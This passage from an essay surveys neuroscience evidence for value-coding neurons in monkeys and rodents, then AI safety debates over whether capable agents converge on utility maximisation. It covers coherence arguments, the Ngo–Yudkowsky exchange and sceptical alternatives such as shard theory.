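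### Neurons that follow value

In 2006 the neuroscientists Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported recordings from single neurons in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, the brain region above the eyes. During the recordings, a monkey chose on each trial between a certain amount of one juice and a certain amount of another.

An experimenter can measure how much a monkey values each juice by varying the amounts offered. Suppose the monkey chooses one drop of juice A over one, two or three drops of juice B, but chooses six drops of B over one of A. When offered one drop of A or four of B, it picks each about half the time. A drop of A is then worth four drops of B to this monkey. This is the same method used to find what chance of the coast was as good as a week in the city.

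*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) describes three groups of neurons found in experiments of this kind. Offer value cells encode the value of one of the juices on offer. The activity of chosen juice cells depends on which juice the monkey picks, and that of chosen value cells depends on how much the picked option is worth. We would expect to find much the same three signals in a machine that took in two values, compared them and produced a choice. In the 2006 recordings, the value signals stayed the same when the juices swapped sides, so they weren't signals about where to look or move.

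A neuron could still appear to respond to value when it really responds to something that goes with value, such as sugar. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's best evidence against this comes from how much a neuron's firing increased with each extra drop of juice. If a drop of juice A is worth four drops of juice B, a value neuron's firing should increase four times as much for an extra drop of A as for an extra drop of B. The ratio of these increases did rise and fall with the relative value of the juices from one session to another.

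This impressed even researchers who were sceptical of value signals. In *Correction*, a note on one of their own papers, McDannald, Esber and colleagues (2014) called it by far the most powerful argument for the 2006 interpretation. Their original paper had suggested that features of the rewards might explain the apparent value signals in several studies. They still thought a mixture of features could produce the pattern, but the mixture would have to give each feature about the weight the monkey gives it when choosing, and it is hard to see how such a mixture would differ from value.

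In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021) gave monkeys choices between bundles of two rewards. As the monkeys drank, they tired of one reward faster than the other. Their choices and the responses of their orbitofrontal neurons shifted accordingly, even though fixed features of the rewards, such as sweetness, stayed the same.

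### Menus and scales

A utility function gives each option a number that doesn't depend on what else is available. In 2008, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad tested whether neurons encode value this way by offering monkeys three juices, two at a time. A neuron that responded to the value of one juice typically responded in the same way whichever of the other two came with it. If a monkey's brain gives every juice a fixed value and the monkey picks the higher one, its preferences are transitive, so it can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. That cycle would be possible if the value of B depended on which juice came with it.

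However, the results depend on where and when an experimenter records. *Transforming absolute value to categorical choice in primate superior colliculus* (2021) studied a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes. Just after a monkey looked at a new item, the structure's response to the item's value depended on the menu. In the last 300 milliseconds before the reward, responses to unchosen items no longer depended on the menu. Someone who had only the early recordings might conclude that monkeys have no stable values.

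We also can't equate a firing rate with a utility, because offer value cells adapt to the range of values on offer. The wider the range, the less their firing increases for each unit of value. For example, if a cell can raise its firing by 20 spikes a second and its juice is worth between 0 and 4 units in one set of trials, each unit adds 5 spikes a second. If the range in the next set is 0 to 8, each unit adds only 2.5. If the rest of the brain just compared firing rates, doubling the range for juice A would halve its apparent value, and the monkey would start to give up A for smaller amounts of B.

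*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that monkeys' preferences stayed the same when the range of values on offer changed. Offer value cells adapt to that range, so the same firing rate stands for different values on different days, just as 20 degrees is a different temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Since preferences don't shift, some later step in the decision must correct for the adaptation. A mentalist who wants to locate a monkey's utilities therefore has to include both the offer value cells and whatever corrects their scale.

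### Stimulating and silencing the region

Value neurons might reflect how much an animal values its options without affecting what it chooses, just as a speedometer needle shows a car's speed without affecting it. To find out, researchers have to change the neurons' activity and see whether the animal chooses differently.

Padoa-Schioppa, Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues did this in 2020 by passing electric current into the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys. Cells for different juices lie next to each other there, so a current excites them all, and its effects on choice could cancel out. The researchers used range adaptation to avoid this problem. If the value of juice A ranges over 8 units and that of juice B over 4, a current that adds 5 spikes a second to every offer value cell is equivalent, by the figures above, to 2 extra units of value for A and 1 for B, so the monkey should lean towards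 A. Low currents did push choices towards the juice with the wider range, while high currents made choices noisier.

The low-current result is more informative because the researchers had predicted a bias in a particular direction from their account of how the cells represent value, whereas many kinds of disturbance could make a monkey choose less reliably. The region may also help compare values, as well as supply them. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019) showed monkeys two options one after the other. When the second appeared, many neurons responded to the difference in value between the two. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, also concluded that the region helps compare values.

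Experiments that switch the region off in rodents have given conflicting results. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, silenced the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex in rats, and the rats went on choosing between goods as before. The same group had earlier silenced the outer part, also without affecting economic choices. In the 2018 study, the silencing did disrupt the same rats' behavior in a task where they had to work harder and harder for each reward, so a faulty technique can't easily explain the result.

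*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, 2020) found the opposite. When the researchers silenced the outer part in mice choosing between juices, the relative value of the juices changed erratically and the mice's choices became more variable. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (Gore, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) found that rats needed both an area of the orbitofrontal cortex and a connected area deeper in the brain to make economic decisions. Padoa-Schioppa co-wrote the first paper, but Gore and colleagues worked separately, so the positive findings don't all come from one laboratory.

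Practice may explain some of the conflict. In 2020, researchers from the laboratory that had silenced the region in rats without effect reported a follow-up in which rats chose between new pairings of familiar foods. Silencing the outer part of the region made it harder for the rats to settle on a preference, but they managed without that part once they had one. If this is right, the region matters most when an animal has to work out what it prefers, and tests that use well-practised choices can miss its contribution.

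### Choosing without values

The best-known case against value signals comes from the neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv, who argued in 2021 that brains may not routinely represent economic value, in the orbitofrontal cortex or anywhere else. They accept that the firing of many neurons varies with value in particular tasks. But an animal could directly learn a policy, which specifies what to do in each situation, and never need to rate its options on a common scale. People who follow rules of thumb may not need such a scale either, even when a utility model fits their choices.

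Well-practised rats choose normally without their orbitofrontal cortex, which is roughly what Hayden and Niv would expect. The low-current experiments in monkeys are harder for them to explain, because if the monkeys were following a learned policy, there is no obvious reason why a current should favour whichever juice has the wider range of values. The neurons also change with satiety, but this is less of a problem, because an animal could learn one policy for when it is thirsty and another for when it isn't.

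Some mentalists would not be troubled if Hayden and Niv were right about neurons. Dietrich and List distinguish the mind from the brain, and reject the programme of explaining actions by brain processes instead of preferences. They take a person's preferences to be whatever plays the role of motivating that person's actions, so no particular group of cells has to correspond to those preferences.

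This defence can make preferences too easy to ascribe. As Thoma notes, a mentalist who defines preferences by their role can ascribe them to any agent whose choices fit the model well. These are exactly the agents that an as-if economist can model, so it becomes unclear what the two disagree about. The example of the polite dinner guest suggests a difference, which is that real preferences ought to have consequences beyond the choices we inferred them from. An animal that has only learned what to do with each familiar pair of juices should fail to show some of those consequences, for instance when it meets an unfamiliar pair.

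The value theory was still considered a plausible account of the region in 2025. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, published that year, traces the theory back to early recordings of neurons that responded to tastes and rewards. Some of these neurons responded to an odour paired with a particular juice, but less strongly once the animal had drunk its fill of that juice. The article also cites work showing that the value cells found in monkeys would be enough to produce choices based on value. But a brain with these cells may still often choose in some other way.

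### A test on unfamiliar pairs

A more decisive experiment would change the value of one juice and test whether the change carried over to a choice the animal had never practised. Suppose a monkey treats a drop of A as worth two drops of B, and a drop of B as worth three drops of C, but has never had to choose between A and C. An experimenter excites only the cells for A, just enough to add the value of one drop of B. A drop of A should now be worth three drops of B.

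If the monkey's brain puts all three juices on one scale, we can also predict how it will choose when A and C are first offered together. A drop of A should be worth six drops of C without stimulation and nine with it, while a drop of B should still be worth three drops of C. If the monkey has only learned one rule for choosing between A and B and another for choosing between B and C, there is no reason to expect either ratio for A and C. Finding both ratios in the first few trials would be strong evidence that something in the monkey's head works like a utility and helps to cause its choices, though it would not show that people have anything similar when they choose a pension.

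The electrodes in the 2020 experiments couldn't do this because they excited the cells for both juices at once. Researchers can use light to excite individually selected neurons in mice, so mice may be the better animals to start with. However, Kuwabara and colleagues found that value cells in mice are organised by location, while those in monkeys are organised by juice. To raise only the value of A in a mouse, the experimenter would always have to offer A on the same side and never offer B or C there while the light was on.

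## The view that capable agents come to maximise utility

Some AI safety researchers expect a utility function to describe any agent better as the agent grows more capable, whatever it was like at the start. They include machines that nobody has built. Their main reason, usually called a coherence argument, is that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes give up things it values and get nothing for them. A capable agent should make fewer mistakes like that.

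### Paying to go round in a circle

The simplest coherence argument is about an agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. No utility function fits these preferences, because the apple's number would have to be higher than the banana's, the banana's higher than the cherry's, and the cherry's higher than the apple's. Suppose the agent has an apple, and each preference is strong enough that it will pay a penny to act on it. A trader offers it three swaps:

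| Trade | Fruit afterwards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Apple | 0 cents |
| Apple for cherry | Cherry | 1 cent |
| Cherry for banana | Banana | 2 cents |
| Banana for apple | Apple | 3 cents |

The agent has its apple back and is three cents poorer. A trader who repeated this a hundred times would make three dollars. Decision theorists call this a money pump, and it supports the transitivity axiom. An agent that prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cherries is safe from this trader if it also prefers apples to cherries. Any of the six possible rankings of the three fruits would protect it.

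The pump works on agents that judge each trade by itself. An agent that foresaw the whole round of trades could refuse the first swap and keep its pennies, but it would be turning down a fruit it prefers. The pump also doesn't address the completeness axiom. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes that any argument of this kind can support that axiom.

### Consistent prices

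Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, extends the reasoning from rankings to quantities in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He imagines a hospital administrator, Robert, who has $100 million to spend and cares only about how many lives he saves. For $10,000, Robert can train nurses in hygiene and save about 100 lives. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three lives, and a liver transplant for a five-year-old costs $1 million and saves one.

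If Robert pays for the transplant but not the dialysis machine, he could save two more lives by swapping them, and have $900,000 left over. Once he has made every such swap, his spending is consistent with a single price per life. He might fund every option that costs less than $500,000 per life saved, except a few too big for his remaining budget, and none that costs more per life.

Yudkowsky adds that Robert may have no such price in his head. If he accepts every option below $500,000 per life saved, rejects every option above $600,000, and has no options in between, $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well. He may even think it wrong to put a price on a life, and just rearrange his choices until he can't find a way to save anyone else.

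The argument also applies to agents who, unlike Robert, have more than one goal. Yudkowsky describes Alice, who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She swaps all 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, and then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with. She gave 4 apples for each orange she received but accepted only 2 or 3 for each one she gave up, and no relative value of apples and oranges can explain that. If her trades did fit a consistent rate, such as 2 apples to the orange, we could use it to give each fruit a utility.

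Probabilities matter when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose someone values bets by multiplying the utility of each outcome by a weight and adding the results, but gives heads a weight of 0.6 and tails a weight of 0.7. We offer them 0.8 of an apple whether a coin lands heads or tails, in exchange for one apple. They value this bet at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they accept and are certain to lose a fifth of an apple. If their weights added up to only 0.9, they would refuse to swap an apple for a bet that pays 1.1 apples either way, because they would value it at 0.99. Only weights that add up to 1 avoid both mistakes.

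Yudkowsky defends the independence axiom using choices that many people make. In a version of a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning $1 million has a utility of 1, the first preference requires 0.9 × u($5 million) to be less than 1. The second requires 0.45 × u($5 million) to be more than 0.5, and therefore 0.9 × u($5 million) to be more than 1, so no utility function can represent both preferences.

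Yudkowsky turns these preferences into a money pump with a switch and a coin. If the coin lands heads, the player gets nothing. If it lands tails, the player gets $1 million if the switch is at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million if it is at B. The switch starts at A. Before the toss, A gives a 50% chance of $1 million and B gives a 45% chance of $5 million, so the player pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin then lands tails, the player prefers the certain million and pays another penny to move the switch back to A.

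Yudkowsky accepts that people can value the feeling of certainty and that this doesn't fit the theory, but he doubts that a minute of comfort is a wise reason to give up a good chance of another $4 million.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that these examples are not proofs. For the full argument, he points to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that any rule for acting on observations either matches the use of probabilities or does worse than some rule that does. But the theorem assumes we already have a number for how bad each possible mistake is, so it supports the use of probabilities better than the use of utilities.

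The essay's conclusion about AI is fairly modest. Perfect coherence takes too much computation, so even a very capable machine will sometimes act incoherently. But if the machine is much more capable than we are, we won't be able to tell when. Yudkowsky therefore expects it to look to us, at least approximately, like an expected utility maximiser. Similarly, a strong chess program makes mistakes, but a club player who can't spot them does best to expect good moves.

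On this account, the utility-maximisation model fits capable agents better partly because they waste less and partly because we are worse at noticing what they waste. As Rohin Shah has objected, any behaviour is coherent for an agent with strange enough preferences, so the account is useful only if we know roughly what the agent values.

### The Apollo programme as evidence

In a long online conversation on 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued about how far this reasoning applies to real minds. Ngo suspected Yudkowsky of relying too heavily on powerful abstractions. Yudkowsky had once stressed that AI systems could become far more capable by improving themselves, but developers then made rapid progress by the more mundane method of training systems with much more computing power. Ngo thought this was typical, because elegant ideas tend to be less applicable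 in the messy real world.

Yudkowsky replied that the idea about self-improvement had not failed, but that something else had happened first. He compared this to a start-up that worries about serving a million users but goes under because it can't hire enough programmers. Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that a forecast based on an abstraction also depends on the premise that nothing else will make the abstraction irrelevant, and that forecasters should state this premise.

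Ngo then asked what a person's utility function is supposed to be about. Yudkowsky answered that utility is a very simple structure. He said a mind weights outcomes by how much it wants them and "paths through time" by how likely they are, then multiplies the two, at least roughly, to decide how much time or money each plan should get. It can do this without words or awareness. Yudkowsky suggested that Ngo would see the point after working out how to pump money from a few dozen agents that seem to violate the theory.

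Ngo's test case was an agent that turns down money out of honour. Yudkowsky thought that either an observer could work out how honour helps the agent reach some outcome, or pressure towards other outcomes wouldn't produce honour. Ngo pointed out that evolution did produce instincts, such as a reluctance to kill, which people don't experience as a means to anything. Yudkowsky thought this showed only that people have poor insight into their own minds.

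Ngo also doubted that a structure which evolved in one environment would work in another, unless the two were very similar or people could reflect on what they were doing. Yudkowsky argued that although the human brain is large, whatever makes its behaviour coherent is simple, and that simple patterns carry over even to situations that are only slightly alike. Yudkowsky's main evidence was the Apollo programme, in which "protein blobs" that evolution had trained to run around the savanna went to the moon.

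The moon landings are good evidence that people can plan in situations unlike any their ancestors faced, but weaker evidence that people maximise utility. The engineers had to compare ways of reaching one agreed goal, which doesn't require anyone to put everything they care about on a single scale. Most of them would presumably also have given the usual answers to Allais's puzzle, and paid a penny to move a switch and another to move it back, which is inconsistent with maximising expected utility.

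Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted. Yudkowsky said that it rarely makes surprising predictions, because common sense already predicts the same things. Evolutionary psychology predicts that people will enjoy sex, for instance, and nobody is impressed, although no other theory of the mind specifically predicts it. Similarly, utility theory predicts that someone who wants money will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making it. Ngo replied that evolutionary theory has nevertheless led to many new predictions, and that utility theory should have done so too if it were as deep as Yudkowsky believed. People often overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know, and testing new predictions is about the only reliable way to guard against this.

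Yudkowsky's strongest reply during the conversation was that we can't avoid relying on some theory. He argued that natural selection and human beings are the only known processes that can solve problems in general, and that we have already seen what both can do. In his view, anyone who refuses to draw conclusions from them will still make forecasts about AI, but with unstated assumptions. He compared our position to that of someone lost in a forest without a map, who should still try to work out which way is north, but with less confidence. Ngo answered that if we are less lost than Yudkowsky thinks, it matters whether the theory implying that we are lost has weaknesses.

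In the comments that followed, Yudkowsky argued that Ngo was treating expected utility like Newton's theory of gravity, when it is more like calculus. We test whether a particular piece of calculus describes how the planets move, but we don't expect calculus itself to make successful predictions. Ngo agreed about calculus, because its application to planets is precisely defined. But he argued that expected utility is precise only in a few artificial settings, and that beyond them it might be no more than a suggestive metaphor. Money also flows, he noted, but that doesn't mean the theory of fluids tells us much about the economy. He thought a successful new prediction would help to show that expected utility is more than a metaphor of this kind.

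Ngo seems to have the stronger argument here. If expected utility is like calculus, we need evidence about each kind of agent before we apply it, just as Newton needed observations of the planets. Yudkowsky did make one prediction that could provide such evidence. He predicted that a large neural network trained until it solves many novel problems should come to weigh outcomes and paths in roughly the way described above. Researchers can now begin to test this by measuring how consistent language models' preferences are.

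A bacterium can often turn one chemical into another and back, and doing both at once wastes energy, much as the agent with the apple wastes pennies. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, predicted that bacteria suppress such loops, however many chemicals are involved. More exactly, he predicted that it should be possible at any moment to assign each chemical a value so that the cell suppresses every reaction that would lower the chemicals' total value.

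Wentworth had seen no experiments on this, and allowed for exceptions where a cell burns energy to respond quickly. But if biologists discovered a wasteful loop and couldn't find any purpose for it, Wentworth would count that heavily against the theory. This prediction is much closer to what Ngo asked for, because it could turn out to be false. If it is true, though, it is evidence that evolution removes waste in organisms that don't plan.

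### Coherence as a force

Grace (2021), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes a more cautious version of the argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Grace accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour, but argues that it can still make some behaviour more likely. If so, coherence would be useful for predicting what agents will do.

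Grace describes an assistant program that agrees to buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for less than the $5 membership offered. An observer could invent a preference that makes these choices coherent, such as a liking for saying yes to salespeople. But if the program actually wants its owner to have a gym, a better gym and more money, and weighs these wants inconsistently from one offer to the next, its concern for the owner's money gives it a reason to change.

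Whether an agent is under pressure therefore depends on what is inside it. Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple in it. One couple are happy to sit and talk. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither person will let the other choose. Both cars are standing still, but the couple who disagree will probably settle the matter and drive off.

An incoherent agent might notice its incoherence and reform itself, its makers might fix it or select a more coherent one, or coherent rivals might drive it out. Grace expects the resulting agent to resemble the original, with less internal conflict. For example, an agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is very unlikely to start wanting to ride dolphins, although that would be just as coherent.

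A more coherent agent will probably also pursue its goals more effectively, because conflict between goals wastes effort. A company that rotates between three chief executives with different priorities will spend much of its time undoing its own work. For these reasons, Grace thinks pressure towards coherence is probably also pressure towards the kind of goal-directed behaviour that worries people about AI.

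It is unclear how strong the pressure towards coherence is. Grace observes that it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), also by Grace, describes what must be true before an agent will reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if it lies in how many preferences fit together. The likely loss must be big enough to be worth the agent's attention, and the prospect of that loss must move the agent towards coherence. The agent must also be able to change its own preferences. If any of these conditions is missing, the pressure may have no effect.

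### What an incoherent agent gains

Grace is also unsure whether an incoherent agent has any reason, by its own standards, to become coherent. The agent with the apple lost three cents through three trades, each of which it considered an improvement, so it could just as well conclude that losing three cents is good.

An inconsistency in one valuation can spread to many others. If an agent values an apple at exactly $1 and also at exactly $2, it will consider it fair to swap one apple for $2 and then buy two apples at $1 each. It must then value one apple the same as two, and by the same reasoning two the same as four. If it also values a loaf of bread at $2, then a loaf is worth both one apple and two. An agent that can justify any valuation can justify becoming less coherent as easily as becoming more coherent.

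In practice, people with slightly inconsistent preferences don't think that everything is worth the same, and Grace's impression is that they grow more consistent with time. Perhaps this is because they trust some preferences more than others. Someone who finds they have paid three cents to get their own apple back is usually surer that they wasted money than that they prefer cherries to apples. A machine, however, might not trust any of its preferences more than the rest.

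Outside pressure doesn't depend on the agent's opinion. An animal that wastes its food will starve whether or not it regards the waste as a loss. But outside pressure only removes waste that matters to whoever or whatever applies it. The makers of the assistant program will stop it from overspending on gyms if customers complain, but they have no such reason to correct circular preferences that never harm anyone. Correcting the overspending would also make the program's preferences more like the makers' own, and any gain in coherence might be a side effect.

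### From behaviour to thinking

Even if these pressures are strong enough to make capable agents behave as if they maximised a utility function, it doesn't follow that the agents think that way. Robert's consistent spending, likewise, doesn't show that he has a price in mind. At least one person who believes that smart AI systems will think this way concedes that the argument needs an extra step, which nobody seems to have explained well.

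Wentworth's comments on the 2021 conversation give a good reason to separate the two claims. Some physical forces are coherent in the mathematical sense but involve no planning. If someone carries a stone along a hilly path and back to where they started, the work they do against gravity on the way up equals the work gravity does on the way down. No route is therefore the equivalent of a money pump, and the stone's height plays the role of a utility function. Conversely, an agent that plans ahead may be quite incoherent if it has so many resources that wasting some does it little harm.

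Training might supply the missing step. Developers score what a system does, so two systems that behave identically get the same score however they work inside. Training can therefore favour one internal method over another only because memory is limited and some situations are unfamiliar. A ranking takes up much less memory than a table of choices between every pair of outcomes, and it lets a system choose between two outcomes it has never seen together. This is a good reason to expect some compact method, but a ranking is not the only one. The traveller who copies a sister's opinions can choose between any two holidays without storing any utilities.

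The argument from search comes closer to supporting this view. A system that solves new problems will often have to generate several plans and compare them, so it needs a standard of comparison. Many chess programs score positions and pick the move that leads to the best score, so the scoring rule is effectively a utility function inside the program. But that function covers only chess. A more general system could use one standard to choose flights and another to write software, and search doesn't require both standards to put the same monetary value on an hour. The system could also skip scoring and take the first plan that passes a test.

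If an agent can rewrite itself, it has a reason to bring such standards together. Suppose it uses one utility function at work and a different one at home. At work, it has an incentive to make itself use the work function at home too, since that would lead to better results by that function, and at home it has the opposite incentive. The conflict ends only when the agent adopts one function, or a fixed rate for trading one off against the other, which is equivalent. This is the most promising of the three explanations, because it gives the agent a reason to change the standards themselves. But it requires an agent that can predict its own later choices, alter how it makes them, and care enough to do so.

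Even then, the agent might correct itself as Robert does, by removing one wasteful choice at a time. We could test whether Robert works this way, or instead applies a maximum price per life, by changing his budget. Suppose the hospital halves it, and the best he can now do is to fund only programmes that save a life for less than $200,000. If he uses a maximum price, he can change that one number and apply it to the whole list. If he removes wasteful choices one at a time, he has to look for improvements all over again, and for a while he may pay $400,000 a life for one programme after cancelling another that cost $150,000 a life. Either method would lead him to the same budget, so we would have to watch him while he was still adjusting it.

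## The view that utility functions are the wrong abstraction

Several sceptics think utility functions draw people's attention to the wrong things, even when the functions fit an agent's behaviour. They accept that someone with enough patience could write down a utility function for a person or a machine. But they think people who reason in terms of utilities stop looking for whatever produces the behaviour, and would understand the agent better with different concepts.

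### Health points

Richard Ngo argued for this view in 2021, in a comment on Grace's defence of coherence arguments. Grace had argued that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has. Ngo objected that nobody can yet say which features of a real agent count as its preferences. Grace had suggested a tendency to produce actions that favour some outcomes over others, but that again describes behaviour. Ngo said he didn't know what it meant to claim that agents have reason to become expected utility maximisers, and he didn't think anyone else did either, though he didn't call the claim false.

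Ngo compared utilities to the health points in video games. A character loses points when it is hurt, and dies when it has none left. One could prove theorems about these points, for instance that in certain games it is always better to have more. The theorems wouldn't teach us much about human health until someone worked out what the points correspond to in a human body. The fact that people also die if they suffer enough damage doesn't show that they have something like health points. Ngo thinks that maximising expected utility relates to having goals as health points relate to human health, and that talking in these terms makes arguments about AI seem stronger than they are.

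Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that such a theorem could be a real advance. He imagined a proof that doctors deciding whom to treat first do best if they assign health points to everyone. In this system, people usually die at zero points, and similar injuries take similar numbers of points from everyone, so a bullet in the thigh takes 5 from anybody. He conceded that the proof wouldn't explain what "damage" is, which would still be worth finding out.

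Ngo conceded in turn that it would be great if health points helped doctors set priorities, and he likened this to the way economists use utilities. But he objected to using them for treatment or design. An engineer trying to build the artificial liver with the most health points would get no help with cells, tissues or metabolic pathways.

Two hypothetical patients each have 6 points and are losing 2 an hour, one because she is bleeding and the other because his liver is failing. A doctor can tell from the points that both have three hours to live and should be seen before a patient with 20 points who is getting worse at the same rate. But the two need quite different treatments, and a doctor who had recorded only the points would have lost the diagnoses needed to choose them.

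Kokotajlo's imaginary theorem is also more informative than the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which has no equivalent of its link between injuries and points. That link would let a doctor predict what a bullet would do to someone she had never met. Kokotajlo is right that a formal quantity can be useful before anyone knows what it corresponds to, but much of his example's appeal comes from a regularity that utilities may not have.

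Another commenter, Adam Shimi, looked for a middle position. Shimi thought the usual mistake is to treat every utility function as equally meaningful. A function that favours only one exact sequence of events hardly looks like a goal, so researchers could use what they know about thinking to exclude such functions. Ngo answered that researchers in symbolic AI, who spent decades trying to build intelligence out of explicit logical symbols, had also wanted to translate concepts into mathematics and had failed badly. He admitted that the analogy was loose. Shimi expected the translation to be easier for someone who only wants to make sense of behaviour than for someone who has to build a working mind. That seems reasonable, but Shimi's approach concedes a good deal to Ngo, because it would depend heavily on facts about thinking.

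### Where utilities come from and why they change

In *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* (2010), Kaj Sotala raised a related complaint about using utility functions to model people. Sotala didn't deny that an "insanely complex" utility function could in principle model a person's preferences. But infinitely many other models could too, and Sotala wanted the one that was most useful and least likely to mislead.

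Sotala's main evidence was a list of gaps that the philosopher Tim van Gelder had drawn up in 1995. Van Gelder thought that they affected nearly all theories based on expected utility, including those that relax the axioms to fit people better:

- The theories don't explain what motivates a person to value an outcome as they do at a given time.
- They treat utilities as fixed, and offer no good account of how or why they change.
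- They don't describe deliberation, with its wavering and distress, or explain how the time people spend on a decision affects what they choose.

Suppose a woman is considering a job abroad, and an economist gives the job a utility of 0.8 and staying at home 0.7. The figures don't show whether she wants the salary or wants to escape from her manager, so we can't use them to predict whether her preference would reverse if the manager resigned. They also don't show that she took three weeks to decide and changed her mind twice.

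An economist who cares only about choices can ignore the wavering unless it affects the choice. Sotala mentions decision field theory, which models how preferences build up during deliberation and predicts that people short of time will more often stick with what they have. The economist could try to close the other two gaps by describing the options in more detail, for example as "the job abroad, while the present manager is still here". But the economist must already know why the woman wants to leave to know that the manager belongs in the description.

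One commenter defended the simple model, arguing that microeconomists can use it to predict quite well how people respond to prices and incentives, and to explain why a ceiling on rents leads to a shortage of homes. The commenter said a more complicated model would have to predict real decisions better to justify the extra trouble. Sotala agreed that treating people as having utility functions can be useful, and regretted not saying so in the essay, but warned against doing it indiscriminately.

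Ngo and Sotala disagree about where utility functions are appropriate. Ngo is content for economists to use them but worries about their use in reasoning about the design of AI. Sotala thought they were a bad model of human beings but a good one for designing an AI, because we want an AI to be predictable and have stable preferences. Sotala's exception for AI makes sense if designers can choose a system's preferences and write them in. It is much less convincing for systems that developers train, because nobody writes down the preferences that training produces.

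A later commenter on an essay about kinds of utility function wrote that if our values aren't stored as utilities, describing a change in them as a change in a utility function is like saying that "a body's center of mass moved" without mentioning the body. A man's centre of mass, the average position of his body's matter, can rise by about 5 cm when he raises his arms, or when he steps on to a 5 cm block. Someone who knew only how far it rose couldn't tell which he had done.

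The centre of mass is a useful summary because it obeys a law of its own. Once a diver has left the board, her centre of mass follows the same curve whether she tucks, twists or waves, apart from small effects of air resistance. Expected utility theory has no comparable law for how utilities change, so a forecaster has to study the person to predict a change in their preferences.

### Crystal spheres

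In a 2010 LessWrong comment on *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, an essay on the evolution of moral intuitions, a programmer who posts as pjeby denied that people maximise anything and argued that they mostly act to keep what they perceive, including their own feelings, within personal tolerances. Another commenter, Perplexed, asked what people do when several options would keep everything within tolerance, or when none would. According to pjeby, the brain passes such cases up to conscious thought, and people then look for more information, a new option or a compromise. Commenters also argued about whether these inner workings matter. Some defenders of utility functions think they don't, because a utility function can model anything.

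Pjeby had written software that applies business rules, and feared that utilities would hide conflicts between rules. For example, a shop might have one rule that regular customers can have refunds and another that nobody gets a refund on sale items. Neither rule is an exception to the other, so they don't settle what to do when a regular customer returns a sale item. If a programmer gave the first rule a weight of 5 and the second a weight of 4, the software would give the refund immediately, and the manager might never learn there was a decision to make. Pjeby thought a machine built this way would lose its "ability to be confused".

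Another participant replied that a utility maximiser can hesitate too. If two options have similar expected utilities and the agent is very unsure of both, its best move may be to gather more information before choosing. This works when the agent is unsure about facts, such as whether the customer really bought the item in the sale. It is harder to apply when the agent hasn't settled what it wants, because calculating the value of information requires settled utilities.

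One defender pointed out that utility functions can represent any agent whose behaviour a computer could reproduce, since they can assign a utility of 1 to whatever action another model of the agent predicts. Pjeby compared this to the crystal spheres of early astronomy. Astronomers who believed that transparent spheres carried the planets could keep adding spheres until their model matched the sky, but the model needed a longer description than Newton's theory to make the same predictions. The defender answered that people accept computer models of bridges even though the models consist of bits and the bridges don't. Pjeby replied that every bridge consists of atoms, but engineers still don't model bridges atom by atom. Since a utility function can be fitted to every possible agent, saying that an agent has one gives no reason to expect one behaviour more than another.

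A thermostat that turns the heating on when the room cools to 18 degrees and off when it warms to 21 illustrates pjeby's point. At 19.5 degrees, the heating is on if the room is warming up and off if it is cooling down, so no ranking of "on" and "off" at that temperature predicts both. A utility function that also took account of the room's recent history would fit, but it would have to include the two temperatures that already describe the thermostat and add utilities to them.

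pjeby is right that universality is not a virtue in itself, but whether a utility function compresses an agent's behaviour depends on the agent. It saves a great deal of space if the agent has a stable ranking of many outcomes. A defender in another thread claimed that utilities also help people prove general theorems, as Tarsney did about power, or compare machines of different designs.

### Shards

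Sceptics also need an alternative to utility functions. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory is the best-known proposal among AI safety researchers. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner worked, describes human values as influences on decisions that are active only in some contexts. Pope and Turner call these influences shards.

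Rewards create the shards. When someone sees a friend smile, their brain's reward system responds, and the brain strengthens whatever thoughts led up to the smile, such as deciding to visit or to tell a joke. Those thoughts then come more readily in similar situations. After many such events, the person has a friendship shard, which affects what they do when something brings friends to mind and may have no effect when they fill in a tax form.

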